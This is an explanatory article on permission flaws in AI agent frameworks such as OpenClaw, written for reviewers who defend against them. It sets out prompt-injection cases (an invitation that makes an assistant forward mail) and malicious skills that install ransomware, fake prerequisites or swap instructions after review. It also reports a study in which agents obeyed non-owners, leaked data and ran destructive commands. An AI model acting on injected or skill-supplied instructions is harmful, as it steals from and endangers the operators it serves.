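# Permission flaws in AI agent frameworks: privilege escalation, OAuth token storage and unapproved network calls

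## How an AI agent gets its permissions

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, accounts and messaging channels. The model only produces text, and the framework carries out the actions specified in that text, such as running a command, sending an email or moving an appointment. Each action requires permission, and permissions come from several places. The operating system lets the framework's process open files, a mail provider accepts a token, and the framework's own settings list who may send it messages. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and grants these permissions.

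Three kinds of flaw can undermine the permissions an operator sets. In privilege escalation, a person or program gains or uses more authority than the operator granted. Flaws in token storage let someone else read the credentials for the operator's online accounts. Unapproved network calls send data to a machine the operator has not approved.

Suppose one person runs an assistant on a home computer. The assistant can use that person's mail, calendar, code-hosting and chat accounts, and it has a shell, so it can run any command the person could type. The person has also installed one add-on, a skill that fetches weather forecasts.

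Much of the public evidence about such assistants comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on January 29. It drew more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, and by mid-April security researchers had filed 470 advisories (notices of a vulnerability). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides the framework into seven components: adapters for messaging channels, a central gateway, a system for plug-ins and skills, a runtime that calls the model, a memory store, the model provider, and a process that executes commands on the user's machine. Each OpenClaw gateway supports one operator or one team whose members trust each other. Other frameworks have a similar structure. For instance, Nous Research's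 *Gateway Internals* describes a gateway that connects the company's Hermes agent to more than 20 messaging platforms.

### From message to action

Suppose the operator uses a phone to ask the assistant whether to bring an umbrella to tomorrow's first meeting. The message reaches a channel adapter, the part of the framework that handles one messaging platform, where the framework can check the sender. OpenClaw's adapter compares the sender with an allowlist, a list of the only senders permitted, then works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts it in the gateway's queue. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels by default respond to a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message.

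The gateway authenticates connections and routes messages and commands. Its job involves both authentication and authorisation. In the standard terms of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation means granting that party access to certain information. In OpenClaw, every program that connects to the gateway presents a device identity. A new device needs approval, after which the gateway issues it a token for later connections. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, direct connections from the same machine can be approved automatically. A desktop app that sends requests and a laptop that executes commands for the agent connect to the same server, but the laptop declares its role as a "node". A gateway that checked a program's identity but not its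 role could let a program that should only execute commands start issuing them.

Next the framework assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads when choosing its next action. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the opening instructions: a base prompt, a prompt about the available skills, files of standing context, and settings for the particular run. The context window also includes the earlier conversation. The framework can limit permissions at this stage by leaving out tools, so that the model has no email tool to call while it answers a question about rain. It can also leave out text that the task does not need. Labeling a passage as coming from outside is a weaker protection, because whether the label has any effect depends on the model.

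The model then returns an answer, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool is a function the model can call, and a tool call is a structured request that gives the function's name and arguments. For the umbrella question, the first call would probably read tomorrow's calendar. The operator cannot rely on the model to enforce permissions. Training makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, but somebody may find wording that gets around the refusal. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* therefore puts the model last in its order of defences, after deciding who can talk to the agent and where it can act, and tells operators to assume that people can manipulate the model.

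The most useful place to check an agent's action is between the tool call and its execution, because ordinary code can then inspect the proposed action. OpenClaw validates the arguments against the tool's schema, a description of the fields and types that the tool accepts. This catches only malformed calls, so it would not stop a well-formed email to the wrong person. Rules and hooks do the actual permission check. Hooks are pieces of code that run before the tool does and can block it. Docker's *Permissions* describes a system that checks deny rules before allow rules and applies the session's safety mode to calls that match neither. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers a kit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In that kit, a tool on the blocked list stays blocked whatever the other settings. In the default mode, calls to a tool that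 no allow rule covers go to an approval function written by the developer, and are denied if the developer hasn't written one.

Shell commands have a separate permission check because one command can do almost anything the operator can. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* states that a command runs on a real host only when the policy, the allowlist and any required user approval all allow it. By default, however, commands on the gateway machine and connected nodes need neither an allowlist match nor approval. OpenClaw describes this as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. For commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, the default policy is to deny them.

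Execution is also subject to checks that the framework does not control. The operating system checks whether the process may open a file, the calendar provider checks whether the token covers the request, and a firewall or proxy, if the operator has set one up, checks whether a connection may leave the machine. All of them treat the request as coming from the operator's account, and it normally carries no record of whether the operator, a skill or a stranger's email prompted it.

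The result goes back into the context window and the model chooses again. In the example, the calendar tool returns a nine o'clock meeting across town, the model calls the weather skill's script with the name of the city, the script fetches a forecast, and the model writes its answer. Anthropic calls each round of tool calls and results a turn, and a complex task can chain dozens of calls across many turns. Much of the returned text comes from outsiders, such as the organiser who wrote the meeting invitation or the web server that supplied the forecast, so a check on the operator's original message does not cover it. The finished answer returns through the gateway to the channel adapter, where OpenClaw also provides a hook that can cancel an outgoing message.

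### Skills and MCP servers

Some of an agent's tools come with the framework. Others come from third parties, often through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Before the protocol was introduced in November 2024, connecting M applications to N tools took up to M × N custom integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Now any application that follows the protocol can use any server that does. The server declares its tools with typed parameters, which give the framework at least the form of each call it passes on. The server may run on a remote machine or on the operator's own machine, where it has the operator's access to the system.

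A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and later released it as an open standard. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in plain prose. The agent loads the full instructions only when a task seems to match the description, which saves space in the context window. A weather skill might contain half a page on when to look up a forecast and a script that retrieves it.

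A skill's instructions enter the context window, where OpenClaw's runtime gives them the same level of trust as the operator, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The skill's script runs with the agent's permissions, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. A reviewer who reads only the script will therefore miss what the skill can do through its instructions. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises operators to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

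Extensions did not always have this much access. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. A plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, the model could call only the operations in a declared list, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Few developers wrote plugins, partly because doing so required programming. Anyone can write a skill, and the format doesn't specify where it runs, so that depends on the framework. The same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation for files and network access. The safety of a given skill therefore also depends on the framework and its settings.

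### Access to online accounts through OAuth

The operator's mail and calendar are stored on other companies' servers, and the agent usually gets access to them through OAuth 2.0, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012. OAuth lets a person give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password.

1. The framework sends the operator's browser to the provider's site with a request that lists scopes. A scope is a named limit on what a token permits, such as reading the calendar without changing it.
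2. The operator signs in to the provider, sees what the framework is asking for, and consents.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the framework with a short-lived code. The framework exchanges the code for an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token.
4. The framework attaches the access token to each request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.
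5. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The framework then presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, with no action by the operator.

The operator consents once, before the agent has received any requests. An operator who grants the scope for sending mail has approved sending email in general, and doesn't return to the consent page for each message. Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which the provider accepts from anyone who presents them. The scope limits what the agent can do in the account, but the provider can't tell whether the operator wanted a particular email to go to a particular address, so the framework has to check.

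Some services don't use OAuth. A chat platform may issue a long-lived token for a bot, and a weather service may require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. OpenClaw can place a skill's key in the environment of the host process, a set of values that programs started by that process usually inherit. It removes the key when the agent's run ends.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

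Reviewers judge such arrangements by ideas much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them come up constantly with agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The weather skill needs a place name and a connection to one forecast server, so under least privilege its script could not open the mailbox.

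The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. The framework must therefore check the assistant's twentieth email of a session just as it checked the first. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes a tool for creating scheduled jobs that keep running after the original chat has ended, so the framework must also check any email those jobs send. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does, because the authority may have changed since.

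Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight design principles as warnings and did not claim that every good design satisfies all of them. Least privilege is especially hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which people install because they do not know in advance which tools a request will need. Fetching a forecast requires very few privileges, but "deal with my inbox" requires access to most of the mail account and perhaps the calendar.

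When nobody has granted permission for a particular action, an agent usually relies on ambient authority, which is the permission a program has because of where it runs. If the assistant starts the weather script under the operator's user account, the script can read the private keys in the operator's home directory, although nobody decided that it needed them.

Ambient authority also makes possible the confused deputy, a program that can be induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write files in that directory,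 which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since customers had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security vendor Semgrep,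 recommends the same remedy for AI agents.

The assistant is more exposed than the compiler. It holds the operator's authority over four accounts and a shell, and it reads text from anyone who can email the operator. The compiler received the file name in a separate field from its instructions, whereas an agent receives instructions and data together in the context window. Prompt injection exploits this by using text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send a meeting invitation whose description asks for copies of the operator's recent mail. When the assistant reads the calendar to answer the question about the umbrella, it also forwards the mail.

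Several of the checks along the request path would pass in that case. The operator sent the original message, the gateway authenticated every connection, the email was well formed, and the token had the right scope. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the runtime has no basis for distinguishing such tool calls from those the operator intended. That seems right, but a framework can still restrict tool calls without knowing anyone's intentions. A rule that the assistant may send mail only to existing contacts, or must ask before it forwards anything, would stop this email regardless of why the model proposed it.

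## Deciding whose authority counts and what is a violation

The operator in the last example did not want the assistant to forward the mail, but no setting prohibited it. Whether this was a permission failure depends on whom the operator trusted with the mailbox, which the operator has probably never written down. A reviewer should write it down before testing anything, because otherwise two competent people can see the same email sent and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

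### A table of parties and resources

A table is enough to record these decisions. Each row is a party whose words or code can influence the agent, including people who have no account on it and don't know that it exists. Each column is a resource the agent can reach. After talking with the operator, the reviewer writes in each cell what the operator wants that party to be able to do with that resource. The reviewer shouldn't copy the answers from the configuration, because the configuration is what is under review. "Nothing" is a valid entry, and the reviewer should treat "not sure" as a finding.

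For the home assistant with the weather skill, suppose the operator has also let a sister message it to find out when the two of them can meet. A reasonable table would be:

| Party | Files | Shell | Tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | All personal files | Any command | All four accounts | Any host |
| Message sender (the sister) | Nothing | Nothing | Calendar, free and busy times only | Nothing |
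| Skill author (weather) | The skill's own folder | The forecast script | Nothing | The forecast server |
| Other agent, if the operator adds one | Its own workspace | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Web page, email or invitation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The tokens column is about using an account. Nobody in the table, including the operator, needs the agent to display the token itself. In the bottom row, the assistant can still read a web page and use its facts in an answer, but the page has no authority to cause an action.

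The reviewer then notes next to each cell which piece of code enforces it. On a default OpenClaw installation, several cells have no code enforcing them.

The sister's row differs most from what happens in practice. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, a sender who is not the owner loses only the tools and commands reserved for owners. The sister can therefore ask for the mail as well as the calendar, and only the model's judgement can stop the agent from complying. Text from people outside the allowlist can also reach the model. In May 2026 OpenClaw documented that, by default, quoted replies and thread history stay in the context window even when their writers could not have messaged the agent directly. A stranger whom the sister quotes belongs in the bottom row, with the web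 pages.

OpenClaw tells operators to treat skill folders as trusted code. The sandbox is off by default, so nothing limits the forecast script to the cells in its row. The framework can also load a changed SKILL.md mid-session, so the row covers both the skill's author and anyone who can edit the folder later.

By default, any agent outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, and send messages to them. Putting a second agent in a sandbox limits what it can read, but according to OpenClaw, this does not hide its own transcripts from agents outside the sandbox.

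A web page's possible effects depend on which tools the model can still use after reading it. For any agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying the tools that read the gateway's configuration, schedule jobs, start sub-agents and message other sessions. Untrusted text can also gain the operator's authority if it is saved to memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of six OpenClaw agents, describes agents that could edit their own memory and instruction files. OpenClaw treats memory files as trusted operator state, so if the assistant saves a sentence from a meeting invitation to memory, that sentence later carries the operator's authority. A reviewer can find this problem by listing which parties can cause a write to those files. Making the files read-only for sessions that handle outside text prevents it.

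### Rival definitions of privilege escalation

Once the table is written, the reviewer needs a rule for deciding which departures from it are privilege escalation. Security engineers, academic researchers and OpenClaw's maintainers use different rules, so they disagree even about ordinary cases.

In conventional computer security, privilege escalation means getting past a boundary that the system enforces. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual forms. On Linux, a user exploits a bug to reach another user's resources (horizontal escalation) or to gain the administrator's rights (vertical escalation). On Android, an app without permission to read the phone's location may get the location through the settings app, which has that permission and so becomes a "confused deputy". Two apps may also combine their permissions,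 with one reading mail credentials and the other sending them over the internet.

A reviewer can prove a finding of this kind only if someone has written a rule. The reviewer can then prove it by showing the rule, the refusal of a direct request, and the route around it.

Ji and colleagues propose a much wider definition for agents: any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent. They state it formally. A user sends a request q, and the system passes through a series of states S_0, S_1, …, S_n until no agent proposes a further action. An action, written τ, is one of two things:

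- a tool call (a, t, args), in which agent a calls tool t with particular arguments
- a message (a₁, a₂, msg) from one agent to another

T_q is the minimal set of actions required to resolve q. An agent performs a privilege escalation if, in any state of the round, it generates an action for which

τ ∉ T_q

that is, an action outside the minimal set. The arguments are part of the action, so sending an email to the wrong address falls outside T_q even if the request required sending an email to somebody.

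For the umbrella question, T_q contains two actions, reading tomorrow's calendar and running the forecast script with the city's name. Forwarding the mail is not in T_q, so it is an escalation, even though every permission check passed. Because the definition needs no prior rule, it directly applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to single actions.

T_q is hard to know. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined", meaning that it assumes someone who already knows the right answer, and they acknowledge that it is often not known in advance. Even in the umbrella question, the script's argument is the city where the meeting takes place, which nobody knows until the calendar tool has returned its result. For "deal with my inbox", no one could list the set beforehand, and two sensible people might list different sets afterwards. The definition works better for judging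 an incident than for preventing one. SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, instead applies written policies to the flow of information between labelled tools.

They also narrow the problem by assuming that tools come from a trusted supplier and that an agent exceeds T_q only when adversarial input prompts it to. Without the second assumption, reading two days of the calendar when the assistant needed only one would count as privilege escalation, and reviewers would have too many findings to work through.

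OpenClaw keeps the conventional enforced boundary but places the main one around the whole gateway. Within the gateway, it trusts anyone who authenticates as an operator and every plugin (code that loads into the gateway's own process) that the operator has installed. It does not count the model as a trusted principal. By default, OpenClaw runs host commands without an approval prompt, which it says is "not a vulnerability by itself". A session identifier selects a conversation but does not authorise anything. A vulnerability report must demonstrate a way past one of the controls that count, which are authentication, tool policy, sandboxing, command approvals and the integrity of the host and its configuration.

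OpenClaw publishes long lists of reports that its maintainers usually close without action. The ones that matter most to a reviewer are:

- prompt injection that does not get past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox
- an operator reading another operator's sessions or chat history on the same gateway
- harmful behaviour by a plugin that a trusted operator installed
- commands that run on the host because the sandbox is off
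- agents on one gateway reading and messaging each other's sessions under the default settings
- attacks that begin with write access to OpenClaw's state directory or the agent's memory files
- weaknesses that follow from a setting labelled "dangerous" that the operator switched on

An earlier version of OpenClaw's policy excluded all prompt injection attacks. The current exclusion is narrower, so a report of a malicious web page leading the agent out of its sandbox is now valid.

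### The same cases under each definition

Three cases show how far the definitions diverge. One is a published flaw in OpenClaw, and the others come from the home assistant.

| Case | Enforced boundary crossed? | Outside T_q? | Vulnerability to OpenClaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client claims administrator rights and the gateway accepts the claim | Yes | No verdict | Yes |
| A meeting invitation leads the assistant to forward mail | Not in the framework | Yes | No |
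| The weather skill's script copies the operator's private keys | No | No verdict | No |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the administrator case. When OpenClaw sat behind a proxy that authenticated users, some clients could declare their own scopes, which the gateway failed to clear, and so obtain full administrative access. This was a violation under both the conventional definition and OpenClaw's, because the client got around a rule the gateway had. Version 2026.3.31 fixed the flaw. The formula from Ji and colleagues does not apply because it covers only what agents do, and here the client acted directly on the gateway with no model involved.

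The verdicts reverse for the invitation. Forwarding the mail lies outside T_q, but OpenClaw's maintainers would close the report, since the agent had permission to send email and the injection bypassed no control. The conventional verdict depends on whom the reviewer counts as a party. The forwarding broke no rule if it is treated as a request from the operator's account. But the assistant gave the stranger the contents of a mailbox that the mail provider would not have let the stranger open directly. That matches the Android confused deputy, where the app obtained a location it had no permission to read. The table settles the question for the reviewer, because the invitation has its own row and the tokens cell in that row reads "Nothing".

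None of the definitions classifies the script's theft of the keys as a violation. The script ran under the operator's account, so the operating system let it read the keys. OpenClaw treats the script's folder as trusted code. Ji and colleagues model the agent's call to the script, which the umbrella question required, but not what the script then does, and they assume that tools are trustworthy. If the skill's written instructions had told the agent to read the keys with its own file tool, the same theft would have fallen outside T_q. The table marks both versions as violations because the skill author's access to files ends at the skill's own folder. A reviewer can find the script version by comparing the table's entry for the skill author's file access with the files the process can open. A sandbox that excludes the home directory prevents the script from reading the keys.

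A reviewer should therefore record separately whether each finding departs from the table and whether it crossed an enforced boundary. If it did both, the framework's developers have a bug to fix. If it departed from the table but crossed no boundary, a boundary is missing, and the operator will usually have to add it because the maintainers have said they will not treat its absence as a flaw.

### Arguments over OpenClaw's trust model

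OpenClaw's position has strong arguments for it when one person runs an assistant on one machine. That person could type any command the agent runs, so a report that the agent can run commands describes what the product is meant to do. If the maintainers accepted every successful injection as a vulnerability, they would have an entry that no patch could close, and it would draw attention away from sandboxes and tool policies, which they can fix.

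The volume of reports also gave OpenClaw's maintainers a practical reason to write down a trust model. The project's founder counted 1,309 advisories, published and unpublished, between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. The founder says the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and maintainers could cite the written trust model when they closed a report. The founder also lists real faults that the maintainers fixed, including authentication bugs, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval process.

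These figures show that the trust model makes triage manageable. They are weaker evidence that the closed reports were harmless, because the maintainers used that model to decide which reports were invalid. Even a well-documented report of mail stolen through prompt injection would be among the 746 they closed.

The main objection is that people do not use the software the way the model assumes. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, shell access and access to a Discord server, then had twenty AI researchers interact with them, some as attackers. The study distinguishes an agent's owner from non-owners, who have no administrative authority over it. The agents complied with non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, and in some cases ran destructive commands. They also resisted some attempts, including a request to help forge email.

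OpenClaw's founder replied that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandboxing, and had presented the results as what users get by default. On this view, OpenClaw is designed so that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools.

The reply is about half right. Shapira and colleagues confirm that they set no restrictions on tools and that some agents could act as administrator, and the people who attacked the agents had been invited. OpenClaw's default pairing codes and allowlists are stricter, but they control only who can reach the agent. For anyone who can, the study's conditions look much like OpenClaw's defaults, which leave the sandbox off and run host commands without asking. The study was safer than a home installation in one respect, because each agent ran on its own virtual machine,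 away from anyone's personal files.

Shared agents also expose a gap in the definition from Ji and colleagues. If a non-owner asks for the owner's mail, and q is that request, then q requires handing over the mail. The action lies inside T_q, so under the definition no escalation has occurred. Ji and colleagues treat a house guest who talks an agent into opening the front door as an attacker, but that judgement depends on the guest's limited permissions, which the formula leaves out. A reviewer who uses the formula again needs the table to check actions against what the owner allowed.

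Installed code raises a similar problem. OpenClaw trusts a plugin because the operator chose to install it, but the operator may know very little about its author. OpenClaw treats its own marketplace, ClawHub, as a trusted source and shows a warning before installing a new package from elsewhere. Yet ClawHub needs constant moderation. The founder says the team closed more than 700 moderation issues there in one month, about 460 of them appeals by skill authors whose work an automated check had wrongly flagged.

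Even when an assistant has only one user, connecting it to a mailbox exposes it to people in the bottom row of the table. Under OpenClaw's model, the operator is responsible for limiting the damage these people can do. This division of labour is defensible, provided the operator knows about it.

### Named roles and separate gateways

OpenClaw has since added controls for teams. Its *Operator scopes* describes named roles, which an administrator assigns to people whose identity the gateway has verified. A role determines which of other people's sessions someone can see, which agents they may run, and the highest scopes any of their connections can hold. It can also require a sandbox. In the documentation's example, maintainers run commands on the host, while guests use the same agent inside a sandbox, each with a separate environment. If the sandbox is unavailable, the guest's session fails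 rather than falling back to the host.

This changes some verdicts. A guest whose commands escape a required sandbox has crossed an enforced boundary, so the report would meet OpenClaw's own test. But the sandbox covers only the session's command and file tools, and OpenClaw lists several paths that the sandbox does not contain. One code-execution mode runs inside the gateway process by default, and some external coding tools have their own permissions on the gateway host. Anyone whose role allows them to view other people's sessions can also see complete shared transcripts, including tool output, from every agent. A reviewer needs to check each of these separately before counting a guest as confined.

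Roles are also optional. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* warns that the role boundary stays disabled if the configuration omits them, and describes roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other. The advice for people who don't trust each other is still to use one gateway each.

An experimental tool called Fleet automates that arrangement. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* explains that Fleet gives each tenant (a customer or group that must stay separate from the others) a complete gateway in its own container, with its own credentials, stored data and channel accounts. The containers cannot reach each other directly over the network, but they can connect to outside machines unless the host's administrator adds a firewall. That administrator can read every tenant's data and tokens, so a hosted agent's table needs an extra row for the host administrator, with full access in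 every column. OpenClaw recommends stronger container isolation or small virtual machines for riskier work, and separate machines for tenants who do not trust the same host.

For the home assistant, a role with a required sandbox would keep the sister's requests away from the operator's files and shell. The sandbox would not limit the calendar token to free and busy times, because it does not change what a token permits. A second gateway would enforce her whole row if its only credential were a calendar token with that narrower scope and the operator also removed the shell and web tools. This requires the calendar provider to offer such a scope.

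## Checking what an installed skill may do

The reviewer's table limits the weather skill's author to the skill's own folder, one script and one forecast server. OpenClaw's default settings enforce none of those limits, because of how a framework loads a skill's text and runs the skill's scripts.

### How a skill reaches the model and the shell

Li and colleagues describe three stages of loading:

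1. When the agent starts, the framework copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the opening instructions that the model reads before any message.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md, and the full instructions enter the context window.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, the agent reads the ones it needs. If they refer to a script, the agent runs the script from the shell and gets back only the output.

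The model always sees a skill's description, so the description can influence it from the moment of installation, even if nobody ever asks about the weather. A reviewer who reads the body of SKILL.md closely but skims the header can miss a problem in the description. The model also matches requests against the description to decide when to load the rest of the skill, which gives the skill's author a good deal of control over when that happens. The script's source code normally stays out of the context window, so if the forecast script also copied the operator's files, the model would see an ordinary forecast and continue as usual.

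In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues analysed, OpenClaw reads SKILL.md files from the workspace and other skill folders before the model's first turn. It passes on the raw text without checking a signature or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. According to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a non-profit security foundation, a skill in OpenClaw's workspace folder takes precedence over a built-in one. Anyone who can write to that folder can therefore replace a built-in skill. A reviewer can catch this by listing the folder each active skill was loaded from.

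A skill's text carries the operator's authority because the framework puts it in the system prompt, alongside the operator's own standing instructions. The model is not supposed to let later messages override those instructions, and nothing marks the skill's text as another person's work. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. That separation does little for skills because their text is supposed to consist of instructions, so a malicious instruction arrives through the same trusted channel as the useful ones.

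Outside a sandbox, a skill's script runs under the operator's user account and has that account's privileges, which is a case of ambient authority. The skill can therefore reach the operator's files either through the model's tools or directly through its script, and a control on one route leaves the other open.

### Declared permissions and the consent gap

A skill's header can include a field called allowed-tools, in which the author lists the tools the skill may use. The standard does not require a framework to act on this field, even though it looks like a permission setting. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it and gives the skill whatever tools the host application allows. If a reviewer tests a skill under Claude Code and then deploys it with the kit, the limit set by the field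 no longer applies.

A permission is enforced only if some code blocks the actions it doesn't allow. To test this, the reviewer can write a harmless skill that declares one tool but whose instructions call for another. The skill can also include a script that tries to open a dummy file outside the skill's folder. If either attempt succeeds, the framework does not enforce that limit. The reviewer has to run the test on the same framework and settings that the operator will use.

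Declarations are also often wrong. *Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares what skills claim to do with what their metadata, code and instructions show, and finds mismatches in most skills. A mismatch is not necessarily an attack, since the skill's author may simply have left something out, but it makes the declaration a poor basis for approval.

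Li and colleagues describe the mismatch between approval and use with two sets. A is the set of all actions open to the agent, and D is the set that a skill declares. The user approves D, along with anything else they noticed in SKILL.md that day. The framework grants A. The difference is the consent gap:

A \ D

A \ D is every action the agent can take that the skill's author did not mention. For the weather skill, D contains one script and one server, while A \ D contains the mailbox, the private keys and the rest of the shell.

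In December 2025 the security research team Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill that converted images to GIFs. Its script also downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files, while the model received harmless-looking output. The approval did not distinguish between converting images and encrypting files.

The approval has no end date either. It covers later sessions, and it also covers later versions because it is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular copy. Someone who takes over the author's account therefore inherits every approval users have given the skill. The fix is to tie approval to a hash of the skill's files and ask again when the hash changes. This is less convenient, since every harmless update would also need approval.

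A hash covers only the files in the skill's folder. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files were harmless but directed agents to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review and gathered users, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. No scanner reported a problem, and the skill's hash would have stayed the same. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, referred to outside instructions that could change in this way. A script that requests the latest version of a software package instead of a fixed one creates a similar weakness. A reviewer should copy outside instructions into the skill's folder, fix each package to a version and hash, and reject the skill if its design makes either impossible.

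### The yahoofinance skill

An attack through a skill can be much cruder than that. The yahoofinance skill, which Suwansathit and colleagues examined, appeared on ClawHub as a tool for retrieving stock data. In its SKILL.md, the attacker claimed that the user first had to install a helper program, and gave directions for getting it from an attacker-controlled location. The skill had no finance function and served only to have the agent pass those directions to the user.

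OpenClaw gave the text operator-level trust because it was in a skill folder. The model then repeated the directions as ordinary setup advice, and users who followed them did so because they came from their own assistant. Nobody checked who had written them. OpenClaw's command policy did not apply because the user, not the agent, ran the program. An approval prompt for the agent's commands or a sandbox around the agent would not have helped either.

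*MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them (86.3%) followed this pattern, using a false prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. The reviewer should check SKILL.md for any installation step that leads outside the package. OWASP advises that agents never carry out such steps without explicit review by the user. Because the user was the person deceived here, the reviewer should also find the program independently through its official publisher, and reject the skill if no such publisher exists.

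### What the scans of public skills counted

Reading every skill by hand is slow, so registries and researchers scan skills automatically. The share of skills flagged in published results ranges from well under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because the studies counted different things.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. The skills that had disappeared may well have been riskier than average. A scanner searched the remaining skills for 14 risky patterns, and a language model then judged the suspicious ones. This process flagged 8,126 skills (26.1%), including 3,671 (11.8%) for privilege escalation.

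"Privilege escalation" here loosely covers skills that ask for more permissions than their function needs, run commands as administrator without a clear reason, or read stored credentials. These patterns show what a skill might do, and most cross no boundary that a framework enforces. By severity, 12.8% of all skills had only careless practices such as unpinned package versions, 8.1% had ambiguous patterns, and 5.2% had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice or an immediate risk.

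The paper lists 94 skills with excessive permissions, 41 with unexplained administrator commands and 52 that read credentials, but those counts come from a sample of 1,218 skills rather than from all 31,132. The sample deliberately included extra examples of rare flaws, so readers cannot scale the counts up to the full set. Li and colleagues cite the study as finding that prompt injection was the most common flaw, but it was the least common of the four categories, found in 209 of the 31,132 skills (0.7%).

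The researchers tested their scanner on 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. Of the 63 skills with a flaw, it found 52 and missed 11, and it wrongly flagged 8 sound ones. That gives a precision of 86.7% (the share of flagged skills that really had a flaw) and a recall of 82.5% (the share of flawed skills that it flagged). If both rates hold for the whole set:

8,126 × 0.867 ≈ 7,045 flagged skills with a real flaw

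7,045 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 8,540 flawed skills in all

This is 27.4% of the 31,132 skills. But precision depends on how common flaws are, and the share of skills with flaws in the test set was higher than the share flagged in the full collection. The paper's correction instead uses recall and the rate of false alarms among sound skills, which gives 26.5%, with a plausible range of 23% to 30%.

The total hardly changes because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out, but either kind of error can mislead somebody deciding about a single skill. On the same assumptions, about 1,080 of the flagged skills have no flaw, and about 1,495 of the 23,006 that passed have one. A clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw from roughly one in four to one in fifteen, which is useful but not enough to justify installing a skill without reading it.

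*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same lead author, examined the same two marketplaces a month later and got a very different number. It counted malicious skills, meaning those that did something harmful and whose code showed intent. Pattern matching and a language model selected 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and watched its files, system calls and network traffic. They found suspicious behaviour in 762. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills.

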